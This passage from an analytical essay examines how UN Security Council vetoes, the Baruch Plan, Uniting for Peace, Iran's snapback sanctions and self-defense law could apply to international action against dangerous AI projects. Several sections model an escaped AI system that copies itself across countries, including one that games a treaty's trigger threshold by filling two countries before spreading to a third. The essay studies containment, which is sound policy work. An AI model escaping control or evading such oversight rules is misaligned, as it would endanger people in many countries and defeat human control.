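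The veto closed that route but did not stop the military action. President Trump had given Iran until that evening to reopen the strait, and pulled back less than two hours before the deadline, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. By 16 April the United States was running a naval blockade, which Iran's ambassador called a "clear act of aggression" in the General Assembly (Anadolu Agency's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026)). In September China and Russia also vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran. By then, after more than six months, the war had reached a stalemate, according to Lederer (2026) in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

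The strikes on Iran are a closer precedent for AI than the intervention in Kosovo. Israel and the United States attacked facilities because of what Iran might later build in them, while inspectors and governments disagreed about how imminent the threat was. A strike on a data center where a developer was training an AI system thought to be dangerous would raise the same dispute about imminence.

### How the option of acting alone changes a vote

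The Council's decisions reflect what its members expect to happen if it fails to decide. Voeten modeled this in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). An outside option is what a party can do if negotiations break down. For a superpower, this often means acting alone or with a few allies.

In a hypothetical example, the possible responses to a crisis range from 0, doing nothing, to 10, a full invasion. The United States wants an 8. China wants a 2 and dislikes other outcomes in proportion to their distance from 2.

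If nobody can act without the Council, a failed vote results in a response of 0. China wants a response of 2, so it will accept any response up to 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is. Now suppose the United States can carry out its response of 8 alone. A failed vote then results in 8, which is six points from what China wants, so China does at least as well by accepting any response up to 8.

The United States also loses money, partners and goodwill by acting alone. If these losses are worth 3 points, it prefers any authorized response above 5 to acting alone. Both countries therefore gain from a deal between 5 and 8. China would refuse all of these deals if the United States could not act alone.

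A reluctant member may let the Council approve more force than that member wants, hoping to keep the response smaller or to retain some influence over it. This could help explain why all fifteen members voted to send inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, when an American invasion already looked likely, and why China and Russia let the American plan for Gaza pass in 2025. A vote in favor or an abstention is therefore weak evidence that a government thinks the action is right.

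In the example, the two countries should always reach a deal. Real negotiations fail partly because nobody knows how much the superpower minds acting alone. If China vetoes because it wrongly believes the United States would not act without approval, the United States goes ahead anyway. Governments also care about how their votes look. Russia's leaders might prefer a large NATO operation they had condemned to a smaller one they had approved.

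The model also helps explain the veto over Hormuz. By April 2026 the United States had been fighting for weeks, so China and Russia had little prospect of limiting its campaign by approving a resolution, and would have gained almost nothing by dropping their objection.

### Acting alone with AI

AI could greatly reduce what a government loses by acting alone, because a government that uses its own AI services needs few partners. If the United States' loss from acting alone in the example falls from 3 points to 1, it accepts only deals between 7 and 8, and China has almost nothing left to bargain over. If the loss falls to zero, the United States has no reason to go to the Council.

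Kosovo and Iran suggest that a lack of authorization does not stop a government that has the means to act, cares a great deal about the result and expects to survive retaliation. Acting without authorization leaves the government without legal cover, which can make allies less willing to lend bases, money or troops. If an operation needs none of these, the loss of legal cover matters little, and even less if the government can keep its part secret. But if it does, the target may blame and attack the wrong country.

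A veto would restrain other kinds of AI-based defensive action much more. Suppose that the best way to contain a project is to cut off its supply of chips and have dozens of countries search their data centers for copies. No government can do this alone, so a veto would probably stop it. The government that wanted these measures might then turn to sabotage, which is more dangerous but which it could carry out alone.

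States without advanced AI have no such alternative, so for them deadlock does mean inaction. If they are worried about a system that the United States or China is building, they can complain in the General Assembly, but they probably could not disable the system.

### How much delay costs

A veto is often one step in a negotiation. Russia has argued that most vetoes reflect tactical struggles rather than disagreements of principle, and the record supports this in some cases.

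| Subject | Veto | Related resolution adopted | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Syria | 20 December 2019 | 10 January 2020 | 21 |
| Aid to Syria | 10 July 2020 | 11 July 2020 | 1 |
| Aid to Syria | 8 July 2022 | 12 July 2022 | 4 |
| Ceasefire in Gaza | 22 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | 3 |

A deadlock of a few days may be tolerable when harm builds slowly. If an aid mandate lapses for four days, trucks wait at the border and people suffer, but the situation is not much harder to deal with on the fifth day than on the first. Governments worried about a training run that will take another six months also have time for a failed vote or two. Repeated failures are harder to tolerate because the harm adds up. In Syria, each veto did a little harm, and the war lasted more than thirteen years.

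A system that copies itself is different because the task of removing it grows while governments negotiate. Suppose it starts on 10 machines and doubles every twelve hours. It would be on 640 machines after three days and more than 160,000 after a week. If defenders can clear 1,000 machines a day, they can shrink the outbreak only while it is on fewer than about 720 machines, because beyond that it spreads faster than they can clear it. It would pass that point in just over three days. A second vote on the fourth day, fast by the Council's standards, would come too late for those defenders.

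The result depends mostly on how fast the system doubles. If it doubled every week, the same defenders would have about seventy days before they fell behind, long enough for several rounds of negotiation. Large systems might grow slowly, because the most capable models need specialized chips and most owners of such chips would notice a stranger using them. A smaller model that runs on ordinary computers could spread much faster. In either case, growth would slow once the system ran short of suitable machines, but by then it might have hidden copies in many countries.

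A delay of a few days may do little harm if the target is one data center and its owner is cooperating. Delay matters most when copies of the AI are spreading from a country whose government denies that anything is wrong, which is also when the members are most likely to disagree.

### The case for accepting deadlock

Some would say that the Council did its job over Iran by authorizing nothing, and that the governments that attacked anyway were the ones that failed. The strikes of 2026 led to the closure of a major shipping route and a war that neither side could finish. Inis Claude's argument that stalemate is better than a great-power war also applies to strikes on AI projects.

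Disagreement can also be a useful warning, as the unilateralist's curse suggests. China may object to a strike on a Chinese laboratory because it wants to protect the laboratory, but it also knows more than anyone else about what is inside. When the Council refused to approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the members who wanted more time turned out to be right about Iraq's weapons.

These arguments are weaker when a permanent member is only protecting an ally, or when copies are already spreading. They also assume that a blocked government will usually stop. If it goes ahead, the target faces a strike with no expiry date, no required logs and nobody else able to halt it. In Kosovo, Russia and China had no say in the bombing and gained influence only at the end, when NATO wanted the Council to approve the peace.

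A reluctant member might therefore do better to abstain in return for strict limits. That would have made little sense over Hormuz, where the campaign was already under way, but it could make sense before an operation begins. However, a government that gets permission by threatening to act alone may make the threat again. AI would make such threats easier to make and more believable, and a rival with similar systems could make them too. Two governments might each demand approval to disable the other's most advanced AI project and say they would act within hours. If the reluctant member abstained on both requests, both governments would have permission, but they might go ahead even if it vetoed them.

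## Rules for acting in spite of a veto

Since 1946, governments have devised several ways to keep a single veto from blocking action against a serious threat. Most leave the UN Charter unchanged and either move the decision to another body or make action the default.

### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to plan the control of nuclear technology. That March, advisers to the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. They left out punishment because they considered it a political question for the Security Council, so their plan would only warn other states of a violation. A state that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the other members could go to war during that time.

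Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the commission in June, thought this was too weak. He expected three months to a year of warning, and wanted penalties that no state could veto. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the commission. A study for the US Congress from the early 1970s describes the violations the American delegation had in mind, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a license. The Security Council would still choose the response, but the permanent members would give up their veto over it.

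This was a reversal for the United States. In 1945 American officials had looked for a way to let the Council override one permanent member. They gave up because their government would not let others send American forces to war without its consent. Baruch's delegation now argued that an exception for atomic energy did not harm the veto, since states would accept the exception freely by signing a treaty.

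The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He had good reason to worry, because most UN members sided with the United States and could have voted for penalties against his country. The Soviet government did accept majority voting for the inspectors' routine work. The study for Congress suggests American negotiators missed a chance to find out how far this concession went.

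Dean Acheson, then the second most senior official in the State Department, thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. Ross recorded Acheson's view in *Memorandum of Conversation* in November 1946. Acheson said that no sanction is automatic, because no sheriff can enforce the law on a great power. He said that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would split almost immediately into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war, whatever the voting rule. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk", but he still wanted an enforcement system as long as nobody relied on it too heavily.

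Accounts of the plan's defeat often get the votes wrong. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), for example, places the December 1946 vote in the Security Council and treats two abstentions as an effective veto. That vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, which adopted the report. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Council eighteen months later.

| Date | Body | Question | Result |
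|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt its first report, including the ban on vetoing punishments | Passed 10–0; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the main findings of the commission's three reports | 9–2, defeated by a Soviet veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the three reports to the General Assembly | Passed 9–0, with two abstentions |
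| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the findings and recommendations | Passed 40–6 |

Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that on the day of the first vote Gromyko still wanted the veto clause removed. By 1948 the American government was mainly trying to show the world who was to blame. In *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, the US State Department gave instructions for the Council meeting, including what to do in the "unlikely event" that the Soviet Union voted yes. The UN General Assembly's *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) records the Assembly's nonbinding approval. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

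The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until much later. The American government could have stopped partway through without losing much, so it had a hidden veto too.

A modern version could list violations, such as hiding a large data center or refusing to shut down an escaped AI system, and bar vetoes of penalties for them. Acheson's objection would be decisive if the violator were the United States or China, but it is much weaker for a company or a small state. Acheson observed that governments could control opium more easily than atomic energy because opium smugglers were individuals. A treaty that only stopped permanent members from vetoing penalties for other countries' violations would therefore be easier to enforce,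 and possibly easier to negotiate.

### Taking the decision to the General Assembly

Four years after dismissing Baruch's penalties, Acheson, now secretary of state, proposed his own way around the veto. The Soviet Union had returned to the Council and could block any further decision on Korea. According to Time magazine, the American plan called for emergency sessions of the General Assembly on 24 hours' notice after a veto, a UN patrol to report from places where war threatened, and specially trained units in each member's armed forces.

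The General Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace in November 1950. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so the permanent members can't veto it. The resolution also asked states to keep trained units ready for UN service, but they never provided them in any useful form.

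The Soviet Union objected that Article 11 of the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question needing "action" to the Council. In 1962 the International Court of Justice read "action" more narrowly, to mean coercive action, which only the Council can order. The court said the Assembly can recommend measures and organize peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned. Lawyers still disagree about whether an Assembly recommendation could make an attack legal when self-defense does not.

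Two crises in 1956 show what the procedure can and cannot do. At the end of October, Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, then joined the attack. The Council called an emergency session over their objections, and within days the Assembly had demanded a ceasefire and begun to organize a peacekeeping force. Britain and France stopped on 6 November and left Egypt before the end of the year. In the same week, the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but the Soviet government ignored it. The main difference was American pressure. The United States refused to support the falling British pound until Britain agreed to leave Egypt, but it would not risk a war over Hungary.

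The procedure is at least quick. Five days after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

Eight weeks later, after a campaign led by Liechtenstein, the Assembly adopted a standing rule that it would meet within ten working days of every veto. The rule guarantees a public debate, after which the Assembly's president sends the Council a summary, but it does not override the veto, as Global Issues explains. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in October 2026 that the debates could not substitute for effective action by the Council. The rule also misses hidden vetoes, because if a sponsor gives up before the vote, there is no veto to trigger a debate.

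The Assembly's power to recommend would be most useful for a chip embargo on a dangerous AI project. A Dutch or Japanese government already inclined to stop sales would find it easier to do so alongside more than a hundred others. But a recommendation creates no obligation, so it does not override trade treaties as a Council decision does under Article 103. The Assembly would also struggle to recommend force against a training run. Uniting for Peace lets it recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a system that has not yet harmed anyone is at most a threat to the peace.

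### Duties and promises to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement. Britain followed this rule in 1947, during its dispute with Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships. Argentina followed it in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

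Council members now rarely follow the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes under Chapter VI. A state can say that the matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, or that it is not a party, and the Council has no judge to settle the question. After Russia vetoed the draft on Ukraine in February 2022, Norway's ambassador argued that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter. Her argument was stronger because the sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII from the text, but the veto still counted.

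The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would have mattered if France had asked the Council to recommend an inspection of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The United States could have counted as a party, and would then have been unable to veto the recommendation. But France would have been a party too, so it would also have had to abstain, and the recommendation would have needed nine votes from the other thirteen members. The United States could have avoided abstaining by calling the attack a private matter between two companies.

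More recent efforts rely on promises. In 2013 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The Secretary-General would determine whether such crimes were taking place if at least fifty UN members asked. Fabius made an exception for cases where a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake. France and Mexico turned the idea into a joint declaration in 2015. That October, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group of smaller states launched a broader code of conduct. States that sign it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

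More than 120 governments, including Britain and France, have signed the ACT code, but China, Russia and the United States have not. Britain and France had not cast a veto in the 25 years before they signed, so they gave up little. Signatories can also easily escape the promise, because each decides for itself whether a draft resolution is credible.

Permanent members could similarly promise not to veto a proportionate plan to stop an AI system that was spreading outside human control. The UN's scientific panel, rather than the Secretary-General, would determine whether this was happening. Its independent finding would make breaking the promise more embarrassing. But Fabius's exception would probably cover every leading American and Chinese laboratory, since both governments regard AI as vital to their security.

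### The reverse veto on Iran

Under a reverse veto, a penalty takes effect unless the body votes to stop it, so a veto protects the penalty. The Council created one in July 2015, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2231. The resolution endorsed an agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. The other participants were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union.

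Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) sets out the procedure, which diplomats call snapback:

1. A participant that believes Iran has seriously broken the agreement first takes its complaint to a commission of the participants, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant may notify the Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
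3. If no member has submitted a draft to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
4. Unless the Council adopts such a draft before the 30 days run out, all the earlier sanctions return.

The draft needed nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could each bring back the sanctions alone by vetoing it, and China and Russia could not prevent this by voting no. China and Russia probably accepted this because their partner Iran got immediate relief and because the arrangement was due to end after ten years. Iran also had some protection, because it had declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the agreement. Bringing back the sanctions would therefore probably also end the agreement.

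The United States tried first, notifying the Council on 20 August 2020 that Iran was in breach. It had left the agreement in 2018 but argued that it was still a participant because resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected the argument. Indonesia, which held the presidency, declined to take the matter further, and no one put a draft to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government acted as if they had not. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

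Britain, France and Germany had never left the agreement. In August 2025 they used the procedure themselves, early enough to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | The three governments notify the Council; they say Iran has over 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, more than 40 times the limit |
| 8 September | South Korea, as president, submits a draft to continue the relief |
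| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian draft to allow six more months fails by the same vote |
| 28 September | The 30 days end and, according to the three governments, the sanctions return |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 expires, according to China, Iran and Russia |
| 12 March 2026 | China and Russia fail to stop a Council discussion of the sanctions committee |
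| 17 September 2026 | China and Russia veto an extension for the committee's expert panel |

The European governments had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Inspectors had lost access after the Israeli and American strikes that June. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran, but it had no deadlines, and nobody could have verified before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out.

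China, Iran and Russia called the notification "null and void", according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They argued that the Europeans had themselves broken the agreement by keeping national sanctions on Iran and siding with the United States, and had not completed the procedure for resolving disputes. The last argument has some basis, because the three European governments had started that procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. But the resolution let each participant decide whether Iran was in serious breach, and the uranium figures gave the Europeans good grounds for deciding that it was.

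In September 2025, sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody needed to use a veto. The reverse veto still decided the result, because under the normal rule China or Russia would have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions, even if nine members had voted for it.

In 2020, when nearly the whole Council thought the United States had no right to trigger the procedure, the sanctions did not return in practice. In 2025 most members accepted the trigger, and dozens of governments applied the sanctions again. Even an automatic rule therefore depends on other states agreeing that it was used properly.

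### Sanctions without monitors

The earlier resolutions had set up a sanctions committee, the 1737 Committee, and a panel of independent experts to report violations to it. Western governments maintain that both returned when the sanctions did. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia argue that the Council's involvement with Iran's nuclear program ended on 18 October 2025, which would leave a committee with nothing to do.

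Russia and China could not keep the Iran sanctions off the Council's agenda. In March, the Council overruled them in a procedural vote, eleven to two with two abstentions (Reuters, 2026). But a year after the sanctions returned, the sanctions committee had no chair and was largely paralyzed (The National, 2026). The panel of experts had no members either. The Council must appoint them by consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

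The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Eleven members voted to extend it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and China and Russia vetoed the extension. The committee still formally exists because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

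The reverse veto restored duties but, in practice, not the machinery to monitor them. China and Russia kept the monitoring panel empty for a year by withholding their agreement to its members, so it had never started work when the veto of September 2026 ended its mandate.

Monitors are also vulnerable where there is no reverse veto. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, points out that in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea, which had documented Russian violations of the sanctions. The North Korea and Iran panels both needed regular renewal under the ordinary voting rule. Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions automatic but left the appointment and renewal of the monitors open to obstruction.

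Without monitors, it is hard to tell whether states are complying with the sanctions. An American official accused Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and of sending it attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. An expert panel could have examined the accusation, but without one, other governments have to decide which permanent member to believe.

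A reverse veto for AI could apply to chip sales. A treaty could let a country buy advanced chips only while it accepted inspections of its large data centers. If inspectors reported a serious breach, sales would stop after 30 days unless the treaty's members voted to continue them. The inspectors' mandate should also continue unless the members voted to end it. Otherwise, a state under suspicion could let the penalty stand but end the inspections by blocking the mandate's renewal.

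This would suit a slow threat, such as a country building up computing power in secret. It would do little about a system already running on chips that the country owned. The treaty would need a strict trigger, because the United States and China might otherwise use it to damage each other's industry. A finding by inspectors would be a safer trigger than a complaint from any one member.

### Self-defense without a vote

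A state that has suffered an armed attack does not need the Council's permission to respond, so governments facing a veto often try to describe their action as self-defense. In 1946, lawyers for Baruch's delegation suggested that an atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preliminary steps, according to the study for the US Congress. A violation would then have given other states the right to act despite a veto.

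The best-known test for acting before an attack comes from a dispute over a British raid in December 1837. A steamboat, the *Caroline*, was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the river at night, set the boat on fire and killed at least one American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate. The British government accepted this standard and argued that the raid had met it.

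Many governments still cite Webster's words, though some hold that Article 51 replaced them in 1945 and allows force only after an attack has begun. On either view, it is hard to justify attacking a project that might become dangerous later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, claiming that Iraq would use it to make bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack within two weeks. A government that destroyed a foreign data center during a training run would make a similar argument with less evidence, because experts understand how a reactor contributes to a bomb better than they understand how a training run might lead to disaster.

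The *Caroline* also resembles a rogue AI in that it was in a country that had not sent it and was not at war with Britain. In recent decades some governments have argued that a victim may use force in such a country if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. The United States made this argument in 2014 when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had clearly endorsed the doctrine by 2016. Others, including Brazil and Mexico, worry that it lets strong states decide when weak ones have failed. The International Court of Justice has generally looked for a state behind an armed attack and has never endorsed the doctrine.

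Suppose an AI system from a company in country A escapes, installs itself in a data center in country B and shuts down the power grid in country C, and hospital patients die as a result. Neither A nor B ordered this. Under the doctrine, C would first have to establish that the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack. It would then ask B to stop the system, offer technical help and give B a reasonable time to respond. If B refused, or agreed and did nothing, C could use only as much force as it needed to stop the system. Disconnecting the machines would be much easier to justify than bombing the building. C would have to report its use of force to the Council immediately.

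Each of these steps is harder with AI. A reasonable time to respond might be weeks for an armed group's training camp, but only hours for a system that keeps copying itself. C may also be wrong about where the attack came from, because an intruder can route its traffic through machines in uninvolved countries. A state can also lose the right to use force if it discovers an attack too late. Australia learned in September 2026 about an intrusion by an OpenAI agent in June. Even if that intrusion had been far more destructive, force used three months after it ended would have looked like punishment, which Article 51 does not allow.

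No one has to approve a claim of self-defense beforehand, so the unilateralist's curse applies to all the governments that can strike the data center. Weak states would also be much more exposed to attack than strong ones, because few governments would tell the United States or China that it was unable to control its own companies and then attack a data center there.

A treaty could revive an idea from Baruch's lawyers by defining some acts in advance as armed attacks, such as knowingly sheltering a system that is disabling another country's hospitals. But a treaty cannot take away a non-member's protection under the Charter. A broad definition would also be dangerous among members, because each could use it as an excuse to attack another.

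### Approval in advance

With all of these devices except snapback, governments decide what to do only after the emergency has started. They could instead approve action in advance by deciding which conditions justify which action. Once those conditions were met, the action would automatically be lawful, and someone would review it later.

The UN Security Council (2016) set up a modest form of approval by default for sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran. The nuclear agreement's commission reviewed each proposed sale and made a recommendation, which counted as approved after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it. Any permanent member could therefore protect a recommendation by vetoing that resolution.

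Council members have been much more cautious about the use of force. They could all vote for resolution 1441 on Iraq because it left open who would decide whether to go to war, and the governments with troops in Kuwait then decided for themselves. An automatic rule for AI would have to specify who makes that decision.

The Council could adopt such a rule by finding that AI systems that spread without permission threaten the peace in general, as it did for the spread of weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. A new treaty could do the same for its own members. The terms might look like this:

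| Part of the rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four of five named laboratories in different countries confirm, from raw machine records, that an AI system is copying itself without permission onto machines in at least three countries |
| Notice | Every government where copies are running has six hours to stop them or ask for help |
| Permitted action | Isolating the affected machines and pausing the copies; no deletion and no physical damage |
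| Time limit | 72 hours |
| Vote to stop | Any eight of fifteen members, at any time, with no veto |
| Going further | Deletion, or more time, takes the votes of eleven members |
| Review | An independent panel reports within thirty days and can award compensation |

The outbreak described earlier began on 10 machines and doubled every twelve hours, and defenders could clear 1,000 machines a day. Suppose the laboratories notice it after a day, when it is on 40 machines, and confirm it twelve hours later, when it is on 80. By the end of the six hours' notice, it is on about 113. If the defenders can isolate machines as fast as they could clear them, they finish in about three hours. If a council took until the end of the fourth day to agree, the outbreak would be on more than 2,500 machines and spreading faster than the defenders could isolate them.

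**False alarms.** Some ordinary software copies itself, including updates and backups, so the laboratories would see many harmless cases. Suppose each laboratory confirms 90 percent of real outbreaks and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless cases, and that their mistakes are independent. The trigger catches 92 percent of real outbreaks. With 1,000 harmless alarms a year, it causes a mistaken operation about once in thirty years. But if all five laboratories use the same detection software, and that software wrongly confirms 1 percent of harmless cases, the trigger causes about ten mistaken operations a year. The laboratories should therefore use different tools, even if some are worse than the best one available.

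The vote to stop gives limited protection against mistakes, because eight governments would have to wake their experts, read technical evidence and agree, possibly within six hours. The permitted action is also reversible, which helps more. If the alarm was false, the owner can restart the paused machines and claim compensation. But three days without a hospital's computers could kill people, so the defenders would need a list of machines that they may not pause without the owner's agreement.

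A company could manipulate the evidence by stealing a competitor's model and planting copies of it in three countries, so that the trigger would shut the competitor down. The laboratories could confirm that the files were genuine, but not who planted them. The rule should therefore allow action only on machines where unauthorized copies are running. Defenders would then pause only the planted copies, and the competitor would suffer little. They could enter the developer's own data center only with separate evidence that copies were still coming from it.

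A government might also try to block the trigger by putting pressure on the laboratories. With a threshold of four out of five, it would need to control only two. The rogue system might also read the rule. If it knew that nothing happened until it had reached three countries, it could fill machines in two countries before spreading to a third. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for other states to check that the defenders had followed them.

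Suppose the copies are running in a data center in the United States, whose government denies that anything is wrong. The government cannot use its veto, because the members have already approved the operation, and it would need seven other members to stop it. But it could declare the trigger invalid and refuse to cooperate, as China and Russia did after the Iran sanctions returned. If foreign engineers then broke into the data center's systems, the American government might treat this as an attack, so Acheson's 1946 argument applies here too.

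An automatic rule could avoid that confrontation by authorizing action only outside the territory of any state that refused entry. Other members would isolate copies of the system on their own machines and in countries that agreed, and block network traffic from the American data center where it entered their territory. They could lawfully do all of this without the American government's consent. The system could keep running inside the United States and might find new ways out, so the defenders would have to keep the blocks in place until the American government agreed to act.

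## Selective enforcement and the immunity of the strongest

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member or authorized force against one. If an automatic rule kept AI-based defenses out of any state that refused them entry, the United States and China would have much the same immunity without a veto.

Selective enforcement means applying a common rule to some violators but not to others in similar cases. The Council is only setting priorities, which is reasonable, when it sends troops to a war that has killed 100,000 people and not to a border skirmish. It enforces selectively when it ignores an equally deadly war because the government responsible has a powerful ally.

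### Why the Council leaves some threats alone

| Reason for inaction | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| A veto holder is a party | Russia's wars in Chechnya | The veto holder's own policy |
| A veto holder protects a friend | American vetoes on behalf of Israel | The friendship, or the voting rule |
| Acting would cost too much | Civil wars in countries with large armies | Cheaper ways to act |
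| Few governments are paying attention | The war in northern Uganda | Better monitoring and reporting |

It is hard to tell from outside whether the Council failed to act on a conflict out of neglect or because of a threatened veto. *Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg, 2022) reports that conflicts in Sudan appeared on the Council's agenda 244 times between 1989 and 2019, while Sri Lanka's civil war, equally long and deadly, never did. Security Council Report names Sri Lanka among the places where threatened vetoes prevented action, so neglect may not explain its absence. Uganda is a clearer case of neglect. Its government had no strong protector on the Council, yet the conflict took more than ten years to reach the agenda, according to *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020).

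AI could reduce inaction caused by cost or inattention. Automatic monitoring would make a dangerous project harder to overlook, and AI services might make it cheaper to stop. But the American and Chinese governments would be just as willing to use their vetoes as they are now.

*Selective Security* (Roberts and Zaum 2008) argues that the UN Charter never created collective security in the classical sense. It finds selectivity in six of the Charter's provisions, of which the veto is the best known. Small states feared that the Council would fail to act, but the drafters rejected proposals to define in detail what counts as a threat. The Charter also provides for self-defense, for regional organizations and for enforcement by only some members. It let the wartime Allies act against their former enemies without the Council's authorization, though that provision has long been obsolete.

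Roberts and Zaum think some of this selectivity is prudent. Governments lend troops case by case, and it is not obvious that the whole world has a strong interest in every civil war. *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* (Binder 2017) cites them on avoiding ill-conceived operations. This is a good defense of refusing to act when action would be futile or too burdensome, but a poor one when action would be easy and an ally of the offender has a veto. It also applies less well to AI, because a system that could spread worldwide would endanger every country, which a distant civil war usually does not.

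### What decides where the UN acts

Critics often say the UN goes where the permanent members have interests. Gilligan and Stedman, in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003), reply that this is nearly true by definition, since no mission can begin over a permanent member's objection. They ask instead which conflicts win the great powers' support.

To find out, they studied sixty civil wars that began or continued after 1988. The UN sent missions to nineteen. The number of deaths was the most consistent predictor of a mission, and they found no evidence that the UN favored former colonies of the permanent members or exporters of raw materials. (A later study did find that economic ties to the UN's leading powers played a part, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *When does U.N. give peace a chance?* (2015).)

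The size of the government's army made the largest difference to whether the UN sent a mission. In the model, a government with an army of average size, 246,000 soldiers, had about a 1 percent chance of receiving a mission in the ninth year of a war if none had come before. With 100,000 soldiers, a mission that year was almost certain. Region mattered too. The UN took thirteen years to send a mission to Cambodia, but the model predicts that it would have sent one to an identical war in Africa in less than a year and to one in Europe in about four months. The model is based on nineteen missions, only one of them in Asia, which is too few to support such exact figures, though later research has also found that peacekeepers avoid militarily strong states.

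In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, Beardsley and Schmidt (2012) compared two explanations for the extent of UN involvement in more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. The severity of a crisis and its risk of escalation predicted involvement significantly better than the permanent members' private interests, meaning those unrelated to the UN's mission of keeping the peace or at odds with it. This finding is fairly favorable to the UN, but involvement is not the same as enforcement, since the UN can put great effort into mediating a crisis without penalizing anyone.

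The Security Council applies strong measures unevenly. Binder's *Paths to intervention* (2015) compared 31 major humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004. The Council responded strongly in thirteen, with sanctions, peacekeepers who had a mandate to fight, or military intervention. It usually did so when suffering was great, international organizations were already heavily involved, and either the crisis was spilling across borders or the government was too weak to resist. These two combinations account for eleven of the thirteen strong responses, and no single factor explained the Council's choices.

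Binder also scored how well each government could resist intervention through its own army, powerful allies or a place in a major power's sphere of influence. Dividing his cases at the midpoint of that score gives the following result.

| Government's ability to resist | Crises | Strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 2 (northern Iraq and Kosovo) |
| Low | 15 | 11 |

The top row includes Russia's two wars in Chechnya and the conflicts in Kashmir and Turkey. The UN sent humanitarian aid to Chechnya and took no action on Kashmir or Turkey.

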